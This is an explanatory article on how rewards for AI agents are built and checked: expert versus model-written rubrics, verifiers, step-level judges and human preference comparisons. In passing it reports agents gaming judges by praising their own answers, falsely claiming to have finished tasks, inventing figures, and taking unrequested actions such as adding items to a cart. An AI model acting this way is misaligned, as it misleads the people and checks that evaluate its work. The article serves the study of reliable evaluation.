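Neither model had trained on the outside benchmarks, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, which test how well a model follows complicated instructions. The small model gained most on the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model still follows an instruction several turns later. Its score there rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, even though Surge's training tasks had only one turn. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over a conversation, but they haven't tested this explanation.

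BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and its parallel part requires several calls at once. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications, many of them unlike customer support, such as managing servers or grading coursework. The share of Toolathlon tasks that GLM 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. These results are stronger evidence than the gains on Surge's own tasks. Toolathlon and τ²-Bench mostly grade by running code, so a model could not do well on them just by learning what a rubric's judge rewards.

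The experiments don't show that rubrics work better than other rewards, because Surge compared each trained model only with the same model before training and with other companies' models. It did not train a model on the same CoreCraft tasks with a programmatic check, a reward model or a simpler rubric. In their February paper, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues credit the CoreCraft gains to three features of the environment, including expert rubrics, and leave separating their effects to future work. The June paper presents the same training run as evidence for rubrics.

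The closest thing to a comparison is with an earlier Meta project, which used rubrics written by a model and gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, while Surge gained 8.4. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects used different models and training methods. They also trained the small model only once, so they do not know how much the result would vary between runs. Both experiments rewarded only the share of criteria met, so neither tested the bonus and penalty terms.

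### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Experts are slow to write rubrics, so many developers ask a language model to write them instead. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already recorded a preference. Experts wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the responses. The same judge model then chose between the responses in each pair, using either the experts' rubric or one it had written itself. DeepSeek-V3.2's choices matched the human preference on 84.9% of pairs with the experts' rubrics and 57.8% with its own. Across seven judges, the gap was between 22 and 28 percentage points.

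The models' rubrics missed many of the experts' criteria and included many that the experts had not thought necessary. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. In one task, a user asked for code that would convert every possible database query from one language to another. The experts' rubric required the response to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle every case. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy was 75.4% with two of the experts' criteria, but about 57% even with as many as 32 generated rubrics.

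Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary work, and it is much smaller between models trained with the two kinds of rubric. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind and found that human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. Gunjal and colleagues made a similar comparison in medicine.

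| Measure | Expert-written or human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: judge matches human preference on hard pairs | 84.9% | 57.8% |
| Rezaei and colleagues: win rate on AlpacaEval after training | 46.4% | 39.5% |
| Rezaei and colleagues: science questions (GPQA) after training | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| Gunjal and colleagues: HealthBench score after training | 34.8% | 35.9% with a reference answer, 32.0% without |

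The HealthBench result suggests that a model can write a useful rubric if it has an expert's answer to work from. Reference answers also help without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 23.9% when the judge rated each response out of ten with no other guidance, and 31.7% when the judge could compare the response with a reference answer. A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much, and combining the two worked best.

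Newer methods test a draft rubric on real responses. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. The model then writes deliberately bad responses, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists their faults. Any fault that the rubric missed becomes a new criterion. The method also drops criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one. This relies on the strong model's responses being better, so it could also favor that model's habits.

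To test their generated rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked responses from eight models by those rubrics and by experts' rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That was the highest of the methods they tried, but the rankings still differed a lot. A model trained with their rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained with rubrics from the next-best automatic method, though they did not train a model on the physicians' rubrics for comparison. They still recommend that experts review every generated rubric.

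Experts can also judge examples instead of writing a rubric for every task. At Vanguard, experts graded about 100 reworded queries and explained their reasons. Bansal and colleagues turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and checked the judge's scores against the experts' grades before training. One rubric could cover every query because the task was always the same. Office tasks vary more, so a single rubric may work less well for them. When Gunjal and colleagues used one general rubric for every medical question, it did worse than rubrics written for each question.

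### Revising the rubric during training

An expert who writes a rubric before training can't foresee everything the model will try. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers, for example by introducing advice as "the most relevant", and judges believed the praise. They also describe a rubric with only one criterion, that the response mentions limewater turning milky as a test for carbon dioxide. A response that meets this criterion gets full marks even if it adds irrelevant chemistry, and gets no extra credit for adding a useful remark.

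The OnlineRubrics method adds criteria to the rubric as training proceeds. For each task, the current model and an earlier version of it each write eight responses. Another model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns only the differences it can point to in the responses into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric, and the judge scores the responses with the longer list.

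Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume that the true quality of a response is a weighted sum of many criteria and that the rubric contains only some of them. They prove that the error in the direction of a training step is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Each relevant criterion that the method adds with the right weight lowers this limit. An irrelevant or badly weighted criterion could increase the error.

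OnlineRubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model compares responses with those of a reference model, from 46.4% with the fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%. Accuracy on GPQA rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Part of the AlpacaEval gain came from longer responses. After correction for length, the win rate was 28.2% for the untrained model, 28.0% with the fixed rubrics and 30.4% with OnlineRubrics. Comparing pairs of responses worked better than having o3-mini look at one response at a time, which gave an uncorrected win rate of 48.1%.

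Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, write the criteria in advance but introduce them one at a time. Every 100 training steps, they add a new criterion and give it half of the total weight, while the earlier ones share the other half. A frozen copy of the starting model compares responses in pairs on each criterion, and a response's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In creative writing, the curriculum-trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores. Human readers preferred the curriculum-trained model's stories in 70.5% of comparisons with the original's. The two training methods differed in both when criteria were introduced and how responses were judged, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed.

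## How accurate are the models that apply rubrics to agents' work?

A well-written rubric still produces a bad reward if the judge misapplies it. In recent tests, the best judges matched expert verdicts on about 90% of criteria for banking spreadsheets and slide decks, and about 95% for errands such as sending messages and booking appointments. The judges do much worse on attempts that look finished but aren't. On one set of such cases, the best of 27 models was right 70% of the time.

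### Why an agent is harder to judge than a text

A model that judges an agent's work may have to examine hundreds of screenshots, several files and a number of changed records, whereas one that judges an essay can usually see everything it needs. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that the judge must decide whether the environment reached the goal, not whether the agent claims it did.

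Turning the work into text makes it easier for a model to read but discards some of the evidence. A spreadsheet cell that shows 102.1 may contain a formula, which updates when its inputs change, or a number that the agent typed in. The extracted text can be the same in both cases. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists formulas, layout and references between files among the properties lost in this conversion.

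### Four designs

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, most of whom work at Handshake AI, compared four open-source verifiers that look at the evidence in different ways:

- AutoRubric reads only the trajectory. It sees each action the agent took and what came back, but it cannot open the files the agent produced.
- Archipelago compares the files from before and after the attempt, extracts the content of the changed documents, and shows it to the model with one criterion at a time.
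- Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed inspection routine, with steps such as finding the relevant files and reading them.
- Gandalf is itself an agent. It has a terminal and a file editor, and decides for each criterion which files to open and what to calculate.

Gandalf runs in the same environment as the agent it grades, so it can open a spreadsheet in its original format with the software already installed there. It starts only after the agent has finished and works on a temporary copy, so it cannot alter what it is grading. It grades many criteria in one session so that it doesn't have to reopen the files for each one.

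Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf themselves. They also wrote a page of guidance on banking conventions for it, while the other three verifiers ran with their original prompts.

### The test on banking work

The test set BankerVerifierBench has 24 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company or modeling a merger. They come from a benchmark whose tasks take a banker five hours on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted half of the 24 tasks and GLM-5 attempted the other half. The rubrics have 2,464 criteria in total, with a median of 104 per task. Two practicing bankers independently judged every criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82). A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements.

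In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria were met. A verifier that marked everything as met would therefore be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. To avoid rewarding this, Dücker and colleagues report F1 on the unmet criteria. This measure combines precision and recall, which here describe how well a verifier catches unmet criteria:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
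```

A verifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a good F1. One that marks every criterion as met scores 0, and one that marks every criterion as unmet scores 0.504.

All four verifiers used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, for these results:

| Verifier | What it examines | F1 on unmet criteria | Wrong verdicts | Cost of grading all 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files it chooses to open | 0.864 | 9.2% | $9.81 |
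| Archipelago | Extracted documents | 0.852 | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Trajectory only | 0.80–0.86 | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, by a fixed routine | 0.702 | 18.5% | $53.25 |

(AutoRubric's F1 is a range calculated from its share of wrong verdicts.)

The difference in F1 between Gandalf and Archipelago is small enough to be chance, but Gandalf cost about a fifth as much. Each of the other three verifiers cost more than the $14.36 spent producing the 24 attempts they graded. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, the gap in F1 widened, with Gandalf at 0.892 and Archipelago at 0.765. AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory for every criterion, which made a single task with GPT-5.4 cost $189, so the researchers stopped running it with that model.

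Gandalf gave the wrong verdict on 9.2% of criteria, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79, close to the 0.82 between the two bankers. But errors add up over a long rubric, and with 104 criteria Gandalf would get nine or ten wrong. It wrongly rejected about 7% of the criteria that were met. If those errors were independent, a flawless attempt would pass every criterion of a 20-item rubric only about a quarter of the time. Such errors distort a reward based on the share of criteria met much less than one that requires all of them.

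The ranking changed on a second set of tasks, from a personal-assistant environment called OpenClaw, where agents manage schedules and contact people. Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of 396 criteria, AutoRubric on 7.6%, Agent-as-a-Judge on 19.8% and Archipelago on 21.8%. The trajectory records whether the agent sent a message, while extracted documents are poor evidence of it. AutoRubric also cost less than Gandalf here, at $1.43 per pass compared with $7.68. Dücker and colleagues haven't released this set, so others can't check the result.

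### What helps a judge

Gandalf's banking guidance and specialized data tools made little difference to its accuracy. When Dücker and colleagues switched them off, separately and together, F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881. One likely reason is that many criteria already state the expected value, as Surge recommends. Grading 16 criteria per session instead of about 51 raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.880 but cost two and a half times as much, and batches smaller than that brought no further gain.

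RewardKit, a verifier that another team developed at the same time, also uses an agent inside the environment. It scored within about 0.005 of Gandalf with three of four models and 0.012 below it with the fourth, and cost 24–44% less. The similar scores suggest that using an agent inside the environment matters more than the details of either verifier.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of access more directly by having the same model judge attempts with and without tools. They replayed each agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then explore. Across 516 attempts at search, data and office tasks, tools raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 narrowly beat the best judge without them, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.75. GPT-5-mini gained most on PowerPoint tasks, where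 its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.76, but only about 0.02 on database tasks. Giving the judges more time to reason didn't reliably help.

Tools may matter less when the text already contains the evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey with the same name as one of the four verifiers, compared five agentic judges on human-preference benchmarks and found uneven gains.

Some criteria remain hard to grade even with access. On the banking tasks, Gandalf was wrong on about 5% of criteria that required finding a particular figure or section, and on 7% of those that required recalculating a metric. It was wrong on 16% of criteria about visual presentation and 15% of those that required tracing a value from one sheet or file to another. No verifier had an error rate below 14% on tracing.

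F1 also hides the direction of the errors, which depends heavily on the judge's model:

| Gandalf's model | F1 | Unmet criteria wrongly credited | Met criteria wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 14% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 3% | 16% |

A developer who worried mainly about false passes would choose GPT-6.1-Sol, even though its F1 is slightly lower. Dücker and colleagues did not train an agent with either version, so they don't know which would improve it more. They also graded only one attempt per task, whereas training depends on distinguishing between several attempts at the same task.

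### How the Universal Verifier works

Experts wrote the banking rubrics. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for agents that browse the web, has a model write the rubric as well as apply it. The process has seven main parts:

1. A model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, without seeing the attempt.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for that criterion.
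3. It notes what those screenshots show, and drops any criterion that turned out not to apply.
4. It scores the rubric once from the agent's written record and again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
5. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
6. It decides separately whether the user got what they wanted.
7. It finds the steps where the agent went wrong and classifies the errors.

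Scoring twice helps to expose invented claims. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard measure by 6.2%, when the page it had just read gave 2.8%. Choosing screenshots for each criterion means the model doesn't have to search the entire attempt at once. The method requires many requests, for example 65 for an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

### Process and outcome scores

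The fourth and sixth parts produce two scores. The process score is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number available, counting only criteria that applied. For comparison with human labels, a process score of 0.8 or more counts as a success. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The process score penalizes an agent for false claims, avoidable mistakes and giving up after one try, but not for obstacles it couldn't control, such as a sold-out product. An agent graded only on process could therefore earn full marks while the user got nothing, but one graded only on outcome would lose credit because a shop had run out of stock.

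Outcome and process scores also differ when an agent causes side effects. In one task, the user asked for a comparison of two shops' delivery terms for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. An agent that takes an unrequested action like this almost always fails on outcome but loses only some of the process points.

### Faults in rubrics that a model writes

Rosset and colleagues found several recurring faults in the model's rubrics and estimated that fixing them accounted for about half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people.

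The model often added requirements that nobody had stated. One user asked for a live music event in Nashville and for songs by the performers. An early rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, so a successful attempt earned only 5 of 9 points. Without those additions, the same attempt earned 5 of 6, enough to pass.

Another fault was to penalize one mistake several times. An agent had to find the member of two boy bands with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The revised verifier deducts points for the wrong name but not for the lookup. (The outcome is still a failure, because the final answer is wrong.)

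The Universal Verifier writes its rubric in a separate step before applying it, because a model asked to do both in one request tended to write criteria that the attempt already met. It also marks some criteria as conditional. For example, if a user asks what a window seat costs on a particular flight, the criterion about the price counts only if the flight exists.

### How often it agrees with people

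Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two older ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on their benchmark, CUAVerifierBench. Microsoft's own annotators labeled 140 of the benchmark's attempts, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labeled the other 106. The table gives the share of bad attempts each verifier passed and the share of good attempts it failed, judged by outcome.

| Verifier and model | False passes, Microsoft set | False fails, Microsoft set | False passes, Browserbase set | False fails, Browserbase set |
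|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older verifiers a newer model reduced their false passes but made them reject more good work. The Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second, while neither older verifier exceeded 0.44 with any model. However, the Universal Verifier fails almost a third of good attempts.

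Both kappas probably overstate the verifier's accuracy. The researchers repeatedly measured agreement on the Microsoft set while developing the verifier, so they may have fitted it to those labels. On the Browserbase set, the annotators judged each attempt twice, first on their own and then after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The table uses the second round of labels. Against the first round, kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that the annotators had judged successful.

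Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. On the Browserbase set, that holds only for the labels people gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. In the first round, before they saw it, the annotators' kappa was 0.57 with one another and 0.39 with the verifier.

Annotators may have changed their minds because the verifier was right. One had accepted an agent's choice of the cheapest used Porsche that met the user's conditions, until the verifier pointed out a cheaper one in the same search results. But people may also defer to a confident, detailed explanation, and 31 of the 34 changes in outcome verdicts went from success to failure. To measure how much each effect contributed, new annotators would have to review the disputed attempts without seeing the verdicts. The low rate of false passes is better supported,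 since it was about 5% even when measured against the first round of labels.

The researchers also gave a coding agent their principles, but not their prompts, and had it design a verifier. In about a day, the agent reached roughly 70% of the quality that a human expert had reached in three weeks. It mostly made small adjustments and missed the structural changes that had helped most. But it did find further improvements when it started from the expert's finished version.

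### Judging single steps

A judge can also grade each step of an attempt, which would give an agent credit for progress on a task it didn't finish. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 305 long desktop tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. One subgoal might be to add a slide to a presentation, and the next to give it a title. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible in the environment, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The annotation took more than 5,000 hours and produced over 67,000 labels.

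The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, came close to independent human reviewers on two of the four questions. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers, and each question counts only if the judge got the previous ones right.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6-Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
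| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of an attempt, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. So for now, giving credit for completed subgoals looks much more reliable than giving credit for each useful step.

The judge rates too few subgoals as impossible. It did so in only 5.1% of steps, while people did so in 15.3%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective, since it can be hard to know whether a menu option is missing or just hidden. That can explain only part of the gap, because two people still agreed on these questions with a kappa of about 0.85 or more.

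Judging all 305 attempts with GPT-5.6-Sol cost about $250, or 82 cents each. A smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, cost about $15 and was right on 91.2% of subgoals. The researchers sent each attempt as a single request that could include hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted such requests, so the results don't show how well Claude or Gemini would judge the attempts.

### Failures that look like successes

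Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested a simpler and more common kind of judge on 1,019 attempts at web, phone and desktop tasks. Each of 27 models read the agent's written record and the last five screenshots, then decided whether the attempt had succeeded. Three people labeled every attempt, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, judging 89.7% of the attempts correctly.

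On 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the human annotators had disagreed, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%, and the average across all the models was 52%. Opus 4.8 was the best model, but about 70% of these attempts were failures, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have been about as accurate. Opus 4.8 passed about 70% of the successes, where such a judge would have passed none, but it also passed about 30% of the failures.

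False passes outnumbered false failures by three to one across all the models and by about two to one among the strongest. Typically, the agent claimed to have finished when it had not, and the judge accepted the claim. Rosset and colleagues cite a similar weakness on AgentRewardBench, an older set of attempts at web tasks, where no judge was right about more than 70% of the attempts it passed.

The judges relied more on the agent's words than on the screenshots. Removing the written record of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Varying which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%, no more than the 6–9% that changed when the same judge was run again on the same input. Scale AI also found that one judge scored identical files differently. This random variation largely averages out in a benchmark, but in training each attempt's score affects what the agent learns.

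Letting the judge reason for longer helped weak models but barely improved the best ones. A majority vote among the top three gained only about one point, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Opus 4.8, a strong judge, cost about $100 for the full set, and at that rate a million verdicts would cost roughly $100,000. Sun and colleagues trained a cheaper judge, OS-Shepherd-35B, which was right on 85.6% of the full set and 62.7% of the hard cases.

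None of these judges could inspect the environment for themselves. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a project in which letting a judge run its own read-only checks on the desktop raised its accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%. Such a judge can test an agent's claim to have finished instead of relying on it.

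## How does a human choice between two attempts become a score?

Someone writing a check or a rubric has to say in advance what good work looks like, whereas someone comparing two attempts only has to recognize it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert says developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer. He adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

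### Running a comparison

The organizer finds someone who knows the work, gives them the instruction and any files that came with it, and shows them two attempts without saying which agent produced which. Software puts the attempts in random order, in case people tend to favor the one they see first. The person picks the better one, though some systems also accept a tie. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, whose middle point means "about the same", with an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no middle point and so forces a choice.

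For the refund, a person who could see both the payment records and the messages would probably rank B first, A second and C third, because B is right, A gives the customer the wrong date, and C gives away $24. A person who saw only the messages would rank B and C equally, ahead of A.

A comparison produces a winner even when both attempts fail. If the agent produces only A and C, people will choose A, even though it leaves the customer expecting the money on the wrong day. The organizer has to ask separately whether the winner is good enough.

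### The Bradley–Terry model

A set of choices is not yet a set of scores. The usual way to convert them is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each attempt a score s and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their scores:

```
P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))
```

This is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as i pulls ahead.

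Suppose 100 people compare B with A, and 80 choose B. Another 100 compare A with C, and 90 choose A. The odds are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, and the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so B is 1.39 above A and A is 2.20 above C. If C's score is set at 0, A scores 2.20 and B scores 3.58. Although nobody compared B with C, the model predicts that B would beat C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3.58)), or about 0.97.

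With more attempts and choices, scores rarely fit every result exactly, so a program searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave every probability the same, so no score marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable work. The model also places every attempt on a single scale. If people preferred B to A, A to C, and C to B, no set of scores could match all three preferences. Lambert notes that preferences about complicated things can be circular like this, and that one number has to combine accuracy, tone, length, format and the rater's own taste.

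Developers use human comparisons to rank finished agents, to test automatic verifiers, and to train reward models.

### Ranking finished agents

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses comparisons to rank models on professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, people who worked in the occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, including one by a human expert. They ranked the deliverables and explained their rankings in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model made three attempts at each of these 220 tasks, and three people graded each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model.

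The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.1, whose deliverables beat or tied with the human expert's 47.6% of the time. It did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. The researchers found this difference by sorting the graders' written reasons, and could not have found it from the win rates alone.

The grading was only partly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok, so an attentive grader could have guessed which model had done the work.

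A loss also gives little information about how bad the work was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human expert's. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new grader thought the model's work was better.

To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is one minus the difference between their scores. Agreement among experts averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected from two graders who each chose win or loss by coin toss.

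Graders agreed most often on the weaker models, partly by chance. GPT-4o's deliverables won only 12.5% of the time, and two graders who picked them at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time, ignoring ties. Disagreement among graders does little harm to a ranking averaged over nearly 2,000 comparisons.

Researchers also use comparisons to rank robots, whose work is hard for a program to check outside a simulation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of verifying what a robot did. It describes human judgment as the closest to the task's intended goal, but also as costly, sparse and sometimes inconsistent. One of its examples is RoboArena, which turns double-blind comparisons directly into a ranking.

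In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used paired comparisons to evaluate seven robot control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, at seven universities. A central server picked two models at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both models from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gave each model a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice.

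The researchers calculated a ranking from 612 such comparisons. They checked it against a reference ranking, which they made by running every model on every task (4,284 runs) and averaging the progress scores. RoboArena's ranking matched the reference better than did a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per model. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

Much of the advantage probably came from the variety of tasks, since averaging the progress scores from the same comparisons also worked well. The choices still added some detail. Evaluators regularly gave both robots the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

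Atreya and colleagues also had to adapt the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions. If a task is easy for both models, or impossible for both, the choice between them is weak evidence of which is better in general. They added terms for the difficulty of tasks and for each model's strengths on particular kinds of task, and estimated them from the choices alone, which improved the ranking. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later project, saves robot time by giving priority to pairs of models whose order is still uncertain.

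### Testing an automatic verifier

Human choices can also show whether a cheaper verifier puts attempts in the right order. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor sells environments and rubrics, says that if an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, the rubric should rank them as people would. Mercor scores ten attempts by the model that the customer wants to improve, and automated systems and human reviewers examine the scores. Sometimes it also tests the grader against recorded human preferences.

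To run such a test, a developer takes pairs that people have already judged and counts how often the verifier gives the preferred attempt the higher score. The refund has three pairs:

| Pair | People choose | Check of the payment records | Rubric with equal weights | Rubric with a penalty for extra refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | tie | B | B |
| B and C | B | B | B | B |
| A and C | A | A | tie | A |

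The check and the simple rubric each rank two pairs correctly and give both attempts in the remaining pair the same score. The rubric with the penalty ranks all three pairs correctly. But a correct ranking does not guarantee a correct pass mark. If a developer set the pass mark at 0.7, A would still pass with its score of 0.75.

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader for GDPval that compares deliverables as the human experts do. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The grader uses GPT-5, and it agreed with people less often about work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favor their own responses. The researchers marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable by the automatic grader, for example because it has no internet access. They still recommend using human experts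 for grading.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a similar agreement rate for a different model judge on GDPval tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

### Why training needs a reward model

People cannot compare attempts as fast as a training run produces them. *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* gives an example with 128 tasks and eight attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts per training step. Putting each attempt into just one pair would take 512 comparisons. At an hour per comparison, as in GDPval, 100 steps would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. Even at five minutes each, a single step would take 43 hours. A larger team would finish sooner, but the total hours of work would be the same, and the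 algorithm would still have to wait for the verdicts before each step. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) likewise describes expert review as faithful to what users want and hard to game, but impossible to scale.

The solution is to have people judge a small sample and train a reward model to predict the rest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work on tasks much harder than researchers had tried before. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time:

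1. The agent acted, and learned from the rewards that the reward model predicted.
2. Software cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behavior and sent pairs of them to people, who usually answered within three to five seconds.
3. The reward model learned from all the choices collected so far.

The reward model gives each moment a reward and adds up the rewards over the clip. The two totals take the place of s_i and s_j in the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the chance that a person will prefer one clip to the other. Training then adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices more probable:

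```
loss = −ln(predicted probability of the clip the person chose)
```

If the model gives a clip an 80% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.22 when the person chooses that clip and 1.61 when they choose the other. The larger loss changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%. Without this allowance, one careless answer about an obvious pair could distort the scores.

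With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, some Atari agents matched or beat those trained on the game's own score, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. With 900 comparisons in less than an hour, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula.

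Collecting all the choices before training worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies became extremely long. As an agent learns, it behaves in ways that weren't in the reward model's training data, and the model may score them wrongly. People therefore have to keep judging new attempts during training.

Clips of one or two seconds also kept people's choices cheap to collect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari run. They found that beyond a certain clip length, the time people need to choose grows roughly in proportion to the length. In GDPval, professionals took 109 minutes on average for their first review of a task's deliverable, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. At that price, 5,000 judgments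 would cost $430,000.

### What raters overlook, and what reward models learn

When people compare long attempts, they may miss faults, and the reward model then learns not to penalize them. Direct measurements of this are scarce. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) points out that non-expert users find it hard to compare or rate the results of software development. Annotators who changed their verdicts after reading the reasoning of Rosset and colleagues' verifier mostly changed them from success to failure. If the verifier was right in most of those cases, people who examine an attempt on their own tend to miss faults rather than imagine them. Comparing two attempts doubles the reading. Raters are probably most likely to miss faults that leave no trace in the finished product, such as a change to an unrelated customer's record.

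A reward model gives a number without a reason, so a developer can't easily tell which faults it ignores. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method called ARGO that produces a readable rubric for a reward model. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate rubrics.
2. A judge uses each rubric to choose between pairs of responses that the reward model has already compared.
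3. Reinforcement learning favors the rubrics whose choices come closest to the reward model's.
4. The results go into the instructions for the next round.

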